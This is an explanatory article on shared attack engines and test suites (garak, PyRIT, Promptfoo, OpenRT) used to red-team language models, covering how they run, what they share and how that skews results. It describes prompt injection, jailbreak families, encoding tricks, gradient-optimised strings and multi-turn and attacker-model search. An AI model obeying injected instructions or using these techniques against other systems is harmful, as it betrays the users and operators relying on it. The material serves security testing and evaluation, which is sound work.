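# Shared attack engines in security testing of language models: how reusable prompt-injection and jailbreak test suites work and how they bias results

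## What is a shared attack engine for testing language models?

A shared attack engine is a collection of attacks on language models, together with the code that runs them, that several security-testing tools share. A language model is a program that developers train on very large amounts of text to continue the text it receives. Chatbots, coding assistants and programs that sort and answer email all run on language models. A person can make these systems misbehave just by writing the right words, a weakness that ordinary software mostly lacks. Testing tools look for this weakness by sending a system many hostile messages and counting how often it misbehaves. Many toolmakers take those messages, or the code that sends them, from the same few sources.

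### One stream of text

The text that a model receives is its prompt. Developers who build an application on a model write a standing set of instructions, called the system prompt. The application combines this with whatever the user types and any documents, web pages or search results it has fetched. The model receives the combined text as one sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and generates its output one token at a time.

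Most of the trouble arises because language models, unlike databases, can't reliably separate instructions from data. A programmer can write a "parameterised" database query, which guarantees that the database will never treat what a visitor typed into a form as a command. That technique closed off SQL injection, for decades one of the most common ways to break into a website. David C (2025), a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that language models have no equivalent, because a model only ever predicts the next token. He thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever fix prompt injection as thoroughly as programmers fixed SQL injection. The US standards institute, NIST (2025), also attributes the problem to the lack of separate channels for data and instructions.

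Developers put tags around the user's words and different tags around a fetched web page, and they train the model to give the web page less authority. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) measured how well these tags work. They trained simple classifiers on the model's internal activity as it read identical passages in different tags, so the classifiers could learn only the effect of the tags. When the style of a text disagreed with its tag, the classifiers mostly followed the style, so a passage that sounded like a user's request was classified as one even when it was tagged as a web page. Attacks also succeeded more often where this confusion was greater. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent (a model that can act through other software) leak data, the success rate was 2% where the measured confusion was lowest and 70% where it was highest.

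### Prompt injection and jailbreaking

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions instead of the application's. The programmer Simon Willison coined the term in 2022. *Prompt injection* (Willison, 2025), his collected posts on the subject, describes a harmless, accidental case. Someone had built a chatbot to answer questions from the documentation for a piece of Willison's software, and asked it for the meaning of life. The application searched the documentation for the closest passage and pasted it into the prompt. The passage was a sample command in some release notes, which asked a model to pose as a witty gerbil, and the chatbot answered as one.

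That was an *indirect* prompt injection, because the stray instruction arrived in a document. A malicious injection works the same way. David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the screening software to approve it. The injection is *direct* when the user types it, for example by asking a translation app for a pirate poem instead of entering text to translate.

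A jailbreak is a user's input that gets a model to do something its developer trained or instructed it to refuse. Suppose a company trains a children's quiz program never to give away the answers, and a child gets them by claiming to be the teacher. This is a jailbreak but not a prompt injection, because it involves no outside document and doesn't need to override an application's instructions. If the company had put the rule in the system prompt instead of training the model to follow it, the same trick would have been both a jailbreak and a direct prompt injection. Willison concedes that the two overlap a good deal.

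Even the organizations that set the terminology use "jailbreaking" and "prompt injection" inconsistently. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), whose lists of common software risks many security teams work from, first gave "jailbreaking" as another name for direct prompt injection in *LLM01*. The later *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection* classes jailbreaking as one form of prompt injection. NIST defines a jailbreak by its purpose, getting around restrictions on what the model may output, and a direct prompt injection by its method, adding instructions to more trusted ones.

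Confusing prompt injection with jailbreaking can mislead anyone reading test results. *garak* (Derczynski, Galinkin and colleagues, 2024), the paper on NVIDIA's testing tool of that name, lists a well-known family of role-play prompts among the tool's options for prompt injection, while NIST describes the same family as a way of jailbreaking. A result labelled "prompt injection" may therefore count mostly jailbreaks. Willison warns of the same mix-up in guardrails, the filters or classifiers outside a model that check its inputs or outputs. A guardrail trained on jailbreaks may stop a user who tries to coax out a dangerous recipe but let through an email that politely asks the assistant to forward sales figures to a stranger, because the email doesn't look like an attack unless one knows what the assistant is for.

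### One automated test from start to finish

*Insights and Current Gaps in Open-Source LLM Vulnerability Scanners* (Brokman, Hofman and colleagues, 2024) compared four testing tools and found that they all work in the same general way. Each tool pairs every attack with an evaluator, which decides whether the attack succeeded, then runs the pairs against a target and compiles a report. The target is the model or application under test, including any guardrails around it. The guardrails matter because the same model can do badly when tested directly but well when tested behind its owner's filters.

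Take a hotel chain whose booking assistant has instructions to keep a staff discount code, HERON, to itself.

The tool starts from a goal, which is what the attack tries to make the target do. Here the goal is to make the assistant reveal the code. To pursue it, the tool uses a technique, such as presenting the request as part of a play. A technique usually comes as a template, a prewritten text with a gap where the tool inserts the goal. The tool may then apply a transformation, a rule that rewrites the prompt, for instance by translating it into Portuguese or putting it in Morse code. One goal, ten templates and five transformations give fifty different prompts. According to Derczynski and colleagues, a probe (garak's word for a test unit aimed at one kind of failure) can send up to thousands of prompts in a run.

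Next, the tool sends the prompt to the booking assistant and stores the reply with it. Microsoft's tool, PyRIT, keeps both the original wording and the transformed version, so that a person can later tell what a prompt in Morse code meant (Lopez Munoz, Minnich and colleagues, 2024).

The evaluator then labels the reply. It can be a rule that searches for certain words, a classifier trained on examples, or a second language model instructed to judge the reply, called a judge. The evaluator's label can be wrong. In the hotel example, a search for "HERON" would miss the word if the assistant spelled it with a space after each letter, and the tool would log a failed attack.

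Then the tool goes round again. It may send the same prompt several times, because a model usually picks its words partly at random and can refuse on Monday what it grants on Tuesday. It moves on to the next template and the next goal, and when the list runs out, it counts. The usual summary is the attack success rate (ASR):

ASR = attempts that the evaluator marked as successful ÷ all attempts

A success means the attack worked, so the hotel wants a low rate. If the suite has 10 goals, the tool sends 5 prompts for each, and the evaluator marks 10 of the 50 attempts as successful, the ASR is 10 ÷ 50, or 20%. Some tools instead report the share of goals that at least one prompt achieved. With the same 10 successes, that share could be anywhere from 20%, if all five prompts worked for two goals and none worked for the other eight, to 100%, if one prompt worked for each goal. Both figures are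 called attack success rate, so a reader needs to know which one a report gives.

### Libraries, engines and suites

An attack library is a maintained collection of attack goals, techniques and ready-made prompts. An attack engine, such as garak or PyRIT, combines a library with the code that runs it against a target and records the results. A test suite is a fixed selection from a library, together with its evaluators and settings. Two teams can therefore use the same engine with different suites and get results that are barely comparable.

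Most attacks in a library are static. A static attack is a prompt fixed before the test begins and sent unchanged, whatever the target replies. Even a prompt written by a language model is static if the tool saved it last year and replays it today. An adaptive attack changes in response to the target or its defence. *Self-Evolving Defense* (2026) describes the adaptive attacker as someone who rewrites the prompt after each refusal, tries a new framing, and gradually learns where the defence stops working. Engines can run both kinds. Derczynski and colleagues write that many of garak's built-in probes follow a set plan, and they acknowledge that this makes an audit brittle. They also added a probe that writes new messages based on the target's earlier replies.

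Static attacks cost little to run, anyone can repeat them, and testers can use exactly the same prompts on different targets. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) used static attacks on 420 cases but adaptive ones on only 40, because running every adaptive attack on the full set would have cost too much. However, static attacks measure resistance only to those particular prompts, and a real attacker can use others. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) argues that nobody should call a defence robust based on static tests alone.

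### Four things that tools can share

When people say that two products "use the same attacks", they may mean any of four things, and each can occur without the others.

The products may share *goals*. Researchers have published lists of requests that a safe model should refuse, and a toolmaker can adopt such a list while inventing all of its own attack methods. *Self-Evolving Defense*, for example, tests with two quite different adaptive attacks that both use the requests in HarmBench, a public benchmark. If a list omits some kind of harm, every test built on it also omits that harm, however clever the attacks are.

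Two test suites may share *techniques*. Brokman and colleagues list Greedy Coordinate Gradient, a published method that automatically searches for text that makes a model more likely to comply, under both garak and PyRIT. Two teams can each write their own program for a technique from the same research paper. Their programs may differ in speed, defaults and bugs, but they share the technique's blind spots.

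Sharing *running code* goes further. One product calls another project's engine behind its own interface and inherits all of that engine's small, unadvertised decisions, such as how many times to repeat a prompt, how long a reply to allow, and what to record when the connection drops. An error in any of these decisions affects every product that runs the code.

Lastly, tools may share *evaluators*, the rules or judges that label the replies. A company could borrow an evaluator without borrowing any prompts, or the reverse. The ASR counts the replies that the evaluator labels as successes, so two tools with the same evaluator will mislabel the same kinds of reply, even if their attacks are entirely different.

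A customer may see none of this. Two products with different names, prices and dashboards can share all four. Even their headline results can differ, because those depend on how the tool groups its findings. garak can group the results of a single run under OWASP's ten risks or under other published classifications, and Derczynski and colleagues point out that different groupings give different top-level results. Two vendors could run identical garak probes against the same booking assistant, group the results differently, and give the hotel chain two reports that look like independent tests.

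How much a second tool's agreement adds depends on how much it shares with the first. Suppose both reports find the assistant safe. If the vendors chose their own goals, techniques, code and evaluators, the hotel has two pieces of evidence. If they shared everything, the second scan was nearly a rerun of the first and could show little more than how much the score varies when the assistant words its answers differently. Most real pairs of tools share some parts, such as a list of goals or a judge, and their developers often don't disclose it.

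## Why do many security tools use the same attack library?

Most organizations that deploy a language model have nobody who could write a good attack library or keep one current. The few teams that did build one mostly gave it away. NVIDIA's garak, Microsoft's PyRIT and Promptfoo are all free, and their licences let anyone build a commercial product on them. For a company that wants to add a security scan to its product, reusing one of these libraries is the obvious choice.

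### From research code to a working test

Researchers who find a new attack publish a paper and sometimes the program they used. That program may be written for one model, one conversation format and one test for success. A tester who wants to try the attack on a hotel's booking assistant has to replace all three. Derczynski and colleagues found that many published attacks needed a lot of rework before they would run in a general setting. When they described garak in 2024, even experienced security professionals had to wait for researchers to release code or rebuild the attack from the paper's description. Interviews with red teamers (people who test a system's security by attacking it) had shown that they learned their methods mainly from Twitter and Discord.

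With garak, someone has to adapt an attack only once, because the code that connects to the target is separate from the code for the attack. The same attack runs against a model from OpenAI, a model from Cohere, or a company's own chatbot. Derczynski and colleagues adapted several published methods this way, including PromptInject, a framework for direct prompt injection, and AutoDAN, which searches for jailbreaks automatically. Another toolmaker who wants AutoDAN can repeat the adaptation or call garak.

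### Nmap, Metasploit and the origins of garak and PyRIT

Network security has worked like this for decades, and Derczynski and colleagues based garak's design on two of its best-known tools. One of them, Nmap, dates from 1997. It sends small packets of data across a network and works out from the responses which machines are there and what services they offer. garak does the same with language, using probes to send prompts and detectors to analyse the replies.

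Metasploit is a shared collection of exploits, programs that take advantage of a known flaw in a system. When someone discovers a flaw, a contributor can write an exploit in Metasploit's format, and other people can then check whether their own systems have the same flaw. The counterpart of an exploit in garak is a probe. A contributor adds a new attack by writing one Python object containing the code that runs it. Derczynski and colleagues noted that OWASP and another group, AVID, had already begun to catalogue the weaknesses of AI applications, but that there was no equivalent of Metasploit for testing those weaknesses.

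The comparison with network scanners is limited because whether a chatbot's reply is a failure depends on what its owner wanted. Whether a network service answers doesn't depend on this, and a second scanner can confirm it. Derczynski and colleagues accept this limit, writing that a model with no policy has no failure mode. A toolmaker who borrows a library of language attacks therefore also adopts its creators' opinions about what counts as bad behaviour, which is much less true of someone who borrows a network scanner.

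The garak paper listed NVIDIA addresses for three of its five authors, though it linked to a code repository under Derczynski's own username. NVIDIA now backs the project. On its website, Derczynski and colleagues claim that many companies have built successful products on garak, but don't name the companies there.

Microsoft (2025) describes PyRIT as the open-source framework of its own AI red team, and the design reflects that origin. Whereas garak runs predefined sets of prompts from a single command, PyRIT is more of a toolkit that programmers use to combine connections to targets, transformations and evaluators into a custom attack. Companies have therefore borrowed whole scans from garak but mainly attack strategies from PyRIT.

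### Scarce skills, changing attacks and auditors' lists

Attacking a language model takes some knowledge of machine learning, and according to Derczynski and colleagues, many security teams have no experience of building, training or testing AI systems. Kaplan, Warnecke and Archibald (2025), who work on a dedicated AI red team at the data company Databricks, say in *BLACKICE* that few organizations have one. Microsoft promotes its scanner partly for a wizard that lets people run a test without writing code, and it expects non-technical staff to use the wizard for compliance checks. They all make testing tools, so they have some interest in describing a shortage of expertise, and none of them quantifies it. Their account is still plausible, because the work needs someone who knows both penetration testing and language models.

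An attack library needs regular updates to stay useful, because developers change live models, sometimes from one day to the next, and attackers look for new methods as old ones stop working. Many projects can't keep up. Agent Security Index's *The best AI red teaming tools in 2026* (2026) listed ten open-source tools on 9 November 2026. Contributors had updated garak, PyRIT and Promptfoo within the previous four days, but nobody had updated AgentDojo, FuzzyAI or promptmap for at least five months. A company that runs garak's code gets new probes by upgrading, while one that wrote its own library has to assign someone to read the papers on new attacks.

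Buyers also want tests that they can repeat and show to an auditor. Agent Security Index advises them to check whether a tool's results map to a list that their auditors know, such as the OWASP Top 10, and whether it can run on every release of their software. Toolmakers advertise these features. TrustyAI, an open-source project, publishes a package that runs garak inside Llama Stack, a toolkit for building AI applications. The package offers a ready-made "OWASP LLM Top 10" scan that takes about eight hours on a small model, and a quick scan with three probes that takes five minutes. garak meets both needs because its probes are already linked to OWASP's categories and it sends much the same prompts from month to month. A company that wrote its own attacks would have to map them to the categories itself and persuade the auditor to accept the mapping.

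TrustyAI's package registers these garak scans as benchmarks, but Derczynski and colleagues intended garak for exploration. They wrote that it would be pointless to treat its results as a benchmark, because users can customize every run and a failure that matters in one setting may not matter in another.

### Who depends on whom

The makers of several testing products document what they borrowed. NVIDIA's *Vulnerability Scanning* describes how NeMo Auditor, a plugin for the company's AI platform, runs garak. Red Hat, which sells the OpenShift AI platform for running models, also uses garak for its automated risk assessment, according to *Test model safety with automated risk assessment*. Microsoft's AI Red Teaming Agent is built around PyRIT, and Microsoft's *Garak Scenarios* shows that PyRIT's developers copied part of garak. The French company Giskard has its own scanner, but its *Run Garak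 and DeepTeam Scanners* explains how to launch those two tools from it.

The last column of the table gives the date at which each maker's documentation described the arrangement.

| Tool | What its makers borrowed | How | What they supply themselves | Documented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeMo Auditor (early access) | garak's probes, detectors and reports | Runs the code | Connection to NVIDIA's platform | NVIDIA, June 2026 |
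| OpenShift AI risk assessment (preview) | garak's attack strategies | Runs the code | Goals and a model-written set of prompts | Red Hat, August 2026 |
| TrustyAI's Llama Stack package | garak's probes and detectors | Runs the code | Ready-made scans by OWASP and AVID category | TrustyAI, May 2026 |
| AI Red Teaming Agent (preview) | PyRIT's attack strategies | Runs the code | Starting prompts, an attacker model, evaluators | Microsoft, July 2025; Microsoft, November 2025 |
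| PyRIT's encoding scenario | garak's method and default prompts | Reimplements the method, imports the data | Evaluator | Microsoft, May 2026 |
| Giskard's third-party scan | garak and DeepTeam | Runs the code | Default settings, a common report format | Giskard, September 2026 |
| BlackIce | 14 tools, including garak, PyRIT, Promptfoo and Giskard | Bundles the tools | Installation, launch commands, optional patches | Kaplan and colleagues, 2025 |

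Three of these products were previews or early releases when their makers described them, so the arrangements may change. The table covers only companies that disclose what they use.

### What each kind of borrowing passes on

A company that runs another project's code, as NVIDIA does in NeMo Auditor, inherits that project's mistakes but also gets the corrections when it upgrades. It can avoid some of the mistakes by replacing parts of the code. Red Hat's customers supply their own judge model, so they aren't affected by the errors of garak's keyword detectors. Microsoft likewise uses its own evaluators in the AI Red Teaming Agent. However, if a PyRIT transformation garbled a prompt, the agent would still send it and might record a refusal that isn't evidence of the target's safety.

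A tool that borrows an attack library can also add errors through its settings. By default, garak collects five replies to each prompt. Giskard reduces this to one, and Red Hat's configuration uses two. Suppose a jailbreak works on the booking assistant one time in five, independently on each try. The chance of seeing it succeed at least once is 67% with five tries (1 − 0.8⁵), 36% with two and 20% with one. Two products that run the same probe from the same library can therefore disagree because one tried less often.

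Giskard's default garak scan also uses only six probes, which the company chose because they are small and need no extra accounts. If a probe fails to load, the scan carries on and lists it as skipped, so a manager who reads only the number of failures could mistake an incomplete scan for a good result. Giskard warns that a run may show no failures because the probes never ran.

Reimplementing a method avoids the original's bugs but keeps its assumptions. garak has a probe that encodes a harmful text, asks the target to decode it and checks whether the target repeats it. PyRIT's developers wrote their own version with 17 encodings, including Morse code and Braille. Both tools count repeating the decoded text as a failure, though this may be a poor sign of real danger. PyRIT's version also uses its own evaluator, which can make mistakes that garak's doesn't. According to a note in Microsoft's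 published sample report, nobody had yet run an official evaluation of that evaluator in that configuration.

*Importing data* also imports any gaps in the original collection. By default, PyRIT's encoding scenario uses garak's texts, which consist of a list of slurs and some web code of the kind attackers plant in pages to run in a visitor's browser. The sample run uses the English list of slurs. Imported data can also become outdated in a way that running code need not. If garak's maintainers correct an entry, a copy keeps the old one until somebody updates it.

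*Bundling* creates much weaker links. Kaplan and colleagues modelled BlackIce on Kali Linux, a version of the Linux operating system that comes with many security tools installed. They did this because AI testing tools often depend on conflicting versions of the same software, so a team using several had to maintain a separate environment for each. BlackIce puts 14 tools into one container, a package that includes everything a program needs to run, and keeps most of them separate inside it. Sharing a container doesn't cause a bug in garak to spread to PyRIT.

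BlackIce's users share the same selection of tools. Kaplan and colleagues picked tools that were already widely adopted, which probably makes the popular libraries even more popular. They also fixed the version of each tool. This lets two teams repeat each other's tests exactly, but it preserves any fault in those versions until someone rebuilds the container. The bundled tools also overlap, since newer versions of Giskard can run garak. A team that treated the two tools' results as independent could be counting some garak results twice.

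### Tools that write their own attacks

Not every tool replays a library. DeepTeam, an open-source project from Confident AI, gives a language model a description of the application under test and asks it to write attacks for that application. Giskard's documentation shows how garak differs. Users also give Giskard a description of the application, but garak ignores it because it sends the same prompts to every target. If the hotel's description of its booking assistant mentioned a confidential discount code, DeepTeam could write an attack that asks for the code.

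DeepTeam separates the harm from the technique and combines them. In Giskard's version, the number of attacks is

number of harm subtypes × attempts per subtype × number of techniques

Giskard describes four subtypes of bias (race, gender, politics and religion). With one attempt per subtype and the five default techniques, DeepTeam would make 4 × 1 × 5 = 20 attacks to test for bias alone. The wording of many attacks might be new, but the techniques have familiar names, such as role-play and gradual escalation over several messages.

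Giskard's own scanner and Promptfoo also write attacks from the user's description. Some products in the table are hybrids. Red Hat has a model write varied prompts for each of eight kinds of harm, and customers can add their own, such as questions about executives' pay at a bank. Red Hat then applies garak's strategies to those prompts. In July 2025, Microsoft transformed a fixed set of starting prompts with PyRIT and also used a model it had trained to simulate attackers. By November it was also generating starting prompts to fit the customer's policies and the tools available to the agent under test.

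Writing new attacks makes it less likely that two tools will miss the same thing, but it doesn't make them independent. When Giskard runs DeepTeam, the user's default Giskard model both writes the attacks and judges the replies. Two tools that use the same model to write attacks may produce similar ones, and both could miss a harm that the model won't write about. Results are also harder to repeat, because DeepTeam writes new attacks on every run. If the booking assistant does better in March than in January, the hotel can't immediately tell whether the assistant improved or the attacks got worse. This helps explain why fixed libraries remain attractive to buyers who want to compare one release with the next.

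### OpenAI buys Promptfoo

On 9 March 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced an agreement to acquire Promptfoo, and a week later Promptfoo reported that it had joined the company. Ian Webster had started the tool on nights and weekends while he led language-model engineering at Discord, a chat service. According to The Next Web's *The open-source AI red-teaming tool used by Fortune 500 companies*, he had found that traditional vulnerability scanners couldn't deal with prompt injection. *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI*, by Webster and his co-founder D'Angelo, claims that more than 350,000 developers had used the tool by the time of the sale and that it had users at over a quarter of Fortune 500 companies. OpenAI planned to build Promptfoo's technology into Frontier, its platform for businesses that run AI agents.

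OpenAI now owns Promptfoo, a tool developers use to compare its models with those of Anthropic, Google and Meta. The Next Web points out that developers had adopted the tool on the understanding that it belonged to no single vendor. Promptfoo says these developers included teams at Anthropic and Google. Sacra's investor research, *Promptfoo Trust Risk Post Acquisition*, finds no compatibility problem, since Promptfoo still works with all the main providers. It expects trouble in purchasing, because companies that use several developers' models may now prefer a tool that none of those developers owns. TinyFish, an AI company, complains in its newsletter that OpenAI had announced no separation between the people who run the open project and those who build OpenAI's own product. It also claims that Promptfoo's default evaluator for attacks runs on GPT-5. If so, Promptfoo uses an OpenAI model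 to classify rivals' replies as passes or failures unless the user changes the setting.

OpenAI promised to continue the open-source project, and Webster and D'Angelo promised to support a wide range of providers. The two also expect OpenAI's money and its research on how models behave internally to improve their work. According to its project page, Promptfoo still compared rival models in April 2026 and used the MIT licence, which lets anyone copy and change the code. If OpenAI neglected the tool or biased it, outsiders could continue developing a copy. TinyFish replies that copying the code is the easy part, and that the 248 contributors and the corporate users might not switch to the copy.

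The objections rest on OpenAI's incentives, but other companies have similar ones. NVIDIA, which maintains garak, and Microsoft, which maintains PyRIT, also develop language models. Several other testing companies have found buyers outside the language-model business. The security company Zscaler announced its acquisition of SPLX in November 2025, and CrowdStrike agreed to buy Dreadnode a year later.

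Bias for or against OpenAI could also arise without bad faith. OpenAI's developers may train their models against Promptfoo's attacks before anyone else sees them, which would favor OpenAI. Promptfoo's engineers may also try out new attacks mostly on OpenAI's models and keep the ones that work, making competitors' models look better by comparison. Because the code is open, anyone can check the default settings and stored prompts, but attacks that a model writes during the test are harder to check. A worried buyer can at least rerun a comparison with an evaluator from a different developer and see whether the ranking changes.

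The acquisition has given developers another reason to use the same tool. In June OpenAI (2026) told customers that it was winding down Evals, its hosted service for testing model outputs, and recommended Promptfoo as the replacement. It said existing tests would become read-only on 31 October and the service would shut down on 30 November. OpenAI's *Red teaming* also directs developers to Promptfoo for attack tests, and offers large customers a managed service. Customers who move have to rebuild their tests by hand, and OpenAI warns them to validate any evaluator they recreate, especially a judge model, before relying on it. Gonzales (2026), in *OpenAI Evals Shutdown*, is more worried about customers who don't move, because their release process may continue to report a pass for a test that no longer runs.

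## What does an attack library contain?

An attack library contains goals, techniques, and records of where each attack came from and which evaluator suits it. Toolmakers divide this material differently, so if one advertises six attack strategies and another 37, the numbers alone don't show which tool tests more.

### Goals

Most goals are harmful requests, such as asking for abuse aimed at an ethnic group or code that damages other people's computers, and the model fails the test if it complies.

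Other attacks try to make the model leak information. The hotel's booking assistant might reveal its discount code, or a model might repeat a stranger's personal details from its training data. garak also has probes for a less obvious leak, in which the model writes a web link whose address contains part of the conversation. If the user clicks the link, whoever runs that website receives the text.

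With agents, the goal is often a hijacked tool call. If the booking assistant can issue refunds, an attacker may want it to refund a stay that never happened. Its reply to the guest can still look normal, so a tester can't tell from the reply alone whether the attack worked.

Garak also tests for some failures that can happen without an attacker in the conversation. One family of probes sends requests for programming help and checks whether the model recommends software packages that don't exist. A criminal could later publish malware under one of those names.

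Most garak probes tie a technique to one fixed goal. garak's *Context-Aware Scanning (CAS)* describes a newer design that keeps behaviours in a separate catalogue. A behaviour is called an "intent" when a probe tries to elicit it. The catalogue has four branches (chat, tasks, meta and safety), divided into numbered categories and then into single behaviours. For example, category S003 covers illegal activity, and one of its five behaviours is giving out software product keys. In July 2026 the maintainers still called the feature experimental and incomplete.

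Testers also want to use the catalogue to establish a baseline, by checking whether a model shows each behaviour in response to a plain request. If a booking assistant gives its discount code to anyone who asks, a role-play that obtains the code hasn't bypassed a defence. A tester who skips this check may credit a technique with successes that a plain request would also have had.

### Six families of technique

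Microsoft's documentation for PyRIT mentions hundreds of attacks in the research literature. Most of them belong to a few families, which test different weaknesses and need different kinds of access. A black-box attack only requires sending inputs and reading outputs. A white-box attack also requires access to the model's internal numbers, or weights, which the developers of most commercial models keep private.

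*OpenRT* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a framework with 37 attack methods and reports how often they worked on 20 recent models. It takes its attack goals from HarmBench and counts an attack as successful when a judge model, GPT-4o-mini, gives the reply the highest of five harmfulness scores. One judge's labels are an unreliable measure of real danger, but they allow a rough comparison between techniques.

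*Role-play and instruction override.* Role-play prompts present a forbidden request as part of a story or game. Instruction overrides tell the model that its earlier instructions no longer apply. Both test whether a model keeps its rules when the framing changes. They are among the easiest techniques to use, since the tester needs only a chat box and one message per attempt. Many of the wordings are old. PyRIT took its early jailbreak templates from a public website that had already gone offline when Lopez Munoz and colleagues described the tool in 2024, so developers have had plenty of time to train against them. Old methods can still reveal differences between models, though. In OpenRT's tests, a 2023 method that nests scenes inside other scenes never worked on Claude Haiku 4.5 but worked every time on Mistral Large 3.

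*Encoding and translation.* The tester writes the request in Base64, Morse code or a language that the model's safety training may have covered poorly. This tests whether refusals depend on the surface form of a request, and whether a guardrail can read everything the model can. Translation usually takes a call to another model, but simple encodings don't. The attack only works if the target can decode the message, so a low success rate on a weak model may only mean that it didn't understand the request. In an old comparison in garak's introduction, many more encodings worked on ChatGPT than on an earlier GPT-3 model, presumably because ChatGPT could read more of them.

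*Optimised character strings.* Here a program searches for text that makes a compliant answer more likely, even if the text means nothing to a person. Let x be the prompt with the added string and y the beginning of the answer that the attacker wants. The program looks for the x that minimises

−log p(y | x)

where p(y | x) is the probability that the model gives to y after reading x. Greedy Coordinate Gradient does this with gradients, which show how a change to each part of the input would change that probability, so it needs white-box access and the hardware to run the model. It tests how the model reacts to inputs quite unlike anything people write.

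Such strings are often easy to filter out because they look like gibberish. Wang and colleagues therefore add a limit on perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a language model:

PPL(x) = exp(−(1/n) Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁))

where n is the number of tokens in x and the sum runs over all of them. Ordinary sentences score low and random characters score high. A tester without white-box access can replay strings that somebody else found on another model. garak offers both options, and Derczynski and colleagues suggest generating new strings for well-protected targets, which may recognise the stored ones.

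In a *multi-turn conversation*, the attacker starts with innocent questions and approaches the goal over several messages. This tests whether the model notices where the conversation is heading or judges each message separately. It works only on a target that keeps the conversation history, and it takes more model calls than a static prompt, which needs two per goal: one to the target and one to a judge. If an attack lasts five turns, and on each turn one model writes the message, the target replies and the same judge assesses the reply, one goal takes 15 calls.

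*Search by an attacker model.* A language model writes an attack, reads the result and tries again. This tests whether any wording works within a given budget, so it can find weaknesses that no library contributor thought of. It needs only black-box access, but it takes many queries, a capable attacker model and an evaluator that gives useful feedback during the search. Lopez Munoz and colleagues demonstrated it on Gandalf, an online game in which a chatbot guards a password at ten levels of difficulty. An attacker based on GPT-4o extracted the passwords for the first four levels. Gandalf kept no memory between messages, so the attacker could learn from failed attempts without those attempts affecting the chatbot's later replies.

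The strongest methods in OpenRT combine several attacker models with multi-turn conversation. One of these, EvoSynth, succeeded on 74% to 100% of requests, depending on which of the ten models that accept images it attacked. Wang and colleagues used DeepSeek-V3.2 as both attacker and planner, except that a second model was the attacker when an attack required understanding images. Many of the 37 separately named methods may therefore produce similarly worded attacks.

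Indirect prompt injection hides instructions in content that the model retrieves, to test whether the model treats data as instructions. The attacker doesn't need to talk to the target, only to place text where the target will read it. According to *MUZZLE* (Syros, Rose and colleagues), agents that browse the web are exposed to these attacks because they act for a user while reading pages that anyone could have written. These attacks take the most work to test, since somebody must build the inbox or website as well as the prompt.

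OpenRT has no group for this last family. Nine of its 37 methods hide or split a request between text and images, which matter only for models that accept images. A tool can therefore have many methods and still miss the main threat to an assistant that reads email.

A technique's family label also predicts its success rate poorly. Wang and colleagues put Mousetrap, which buries a request in layers of logic, in the same group as Prefill, which supplies the first words of the answer. On GPT-5.2, Mousetrap succeeded on 97.5% of requests and Prefill on 1%, so a library with one technique from each family covers less than it seems to.

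### The records attached to an attack

Each garak probe includes metadata as well as prompts. According to garak's *Writing a Probe*, contributors should link to the source of an attack, preferably a research paper, or otherwise a blog or social media post. They also state the goal as a short command, give its code from the catalogue of behaviours, name the detector that should evaluate the replies, and say whether the probe belongs in the default scan.

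The maintainers use some of this information to decide what to accept. A new probe should do something that existing probes don't, and its contributor should have a paper or experiments showing that it works. The probe should contain at least 30 varied prompts, because garak gives every probe a percentage score however many prompts it has. The maintainers ask contributors to name probes after the technique, because one technique may serve many goals. For example, a probe that swaps characters to obtain violent text should have a name that mentions the swapping.

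Category tags show which risk a probe concerns. garak takes its tags from the OWASP and AVID lists, and sometimes from CWE, an older catalogue of software weaknesses. Its probe for attacking agents through their tools has three OWASP tags, so a report that adds up failures by category could count the same failure three times.

The tags also omit the edition of the OWASP list, which OWASP has renumbered. The agent probe is tagged "llm08", which in the first edition meant "excessive agency", or giving a model too much power to act. In the 2025 edition, excessive agency is number six, and the probe's own reference link leads to that entry. Number eight now refers to weaknesses in the stored numerical representations that applications use for search. A product that matched the tag to the 2025 list would put the result of a sound test under the wrong heading.

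PyRIT's users do more of this work themselves. According to the Cloud Security Alliance's *Evaluating PyRIT for Agentic AI Red Teaming* (2026), PyRIT has no attack classification of its own, though users can build attacks from other people's lists. Users also choose the scorer, whereas a garak probe comes with an assigned detector.

### garak, PyRIT and OpenRT side by side

*Securing Your AI Agents Before They Ship* (vsriramdas, 2026), written by a Microsoft employee, gives the most detailed recent count of PyRIT's parts. garak's introduction for version 0.15.0 lists 21 families of probes. One of these only sends an empty prompt, and the list omits at least two families that garak's reference pages describe.

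| Part | garak | PyRIT | OpenRT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goals | Usually fixed in each probe; experimental catalogue in four branches | More than 53 datasets | Any list the user loads; HarmBench in the published tests |
| Techniques | 21 probe families in the introductory list | 6 attack strategies | 37 methods, 2 of them white-box |
| Transformations | Buffs, such as paraphrase and encoding | More than 70 converters | Counted among the methods |
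| Evaluators | A detector named by each probe | More than 20 scorers, chosen by the user | Keyword search, or a judge model with a five-point scale |
| Targets | Model services, local models, web interfaces, Python functions | More than 10 kinds, including web pages and storage | Online services and local models |
| Risk categories | Tags for OWASP, AVID and others | Left to the user | Whatever the loaded list supplies |

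As the rows show, the headline numbers aren't comparable because the tools count different things. OpenRT counts a cipher as one of its 37 methods, but in PyRIT it would be one of the 70 converters. A garak family may contain several techniques, many variants of one technique, or a set of questions that a model should refuse to answer.

Even for PyRIT alone, the number of attacks varies by source. The April 2026 post gives six attack strategies. Wang and colleagues credit PyRIT with nine methods, counting only attacks from peer-reviewed papers and treating variants as one. Microsoft (2025) advertises more than 20 strategies for the AI Red Teaming Agent, which is built around PyRIT, and that number probably includes encodings. *Augustus* (2026), the documentation for another open-source scanner, claims more than 210 attacks. The differences between these figures mostly reflect how each source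 defines an attack, so they are a poor basis for ranking the products.

Dataset counts have a similar problem. XSTest, one of the PyRIT collections that the post calls adversarial, consists largely of harmless questions that sound dangerous. It is meant to catch models that refuse too much, so a high rate of compliance with those questions is a good result.

The Cloud Security Alliance complains that PyRIT has no official, curated library of attack patterns and that users have to develop their own datasets. This seems to conflict with the count of 53 datasets. The Alliance may have been looking for attacks organised by threats to agents, such as tampering with an agent's memory, while the collections that the post names consist mainly of harmful requests and jailbreaks. The evaluation may also describe an older version, since it refers to DuckDB and "orchestrators", both features of the 2024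 design. Microsoft's current documentation describes other databases and calls the attack components "attacks".

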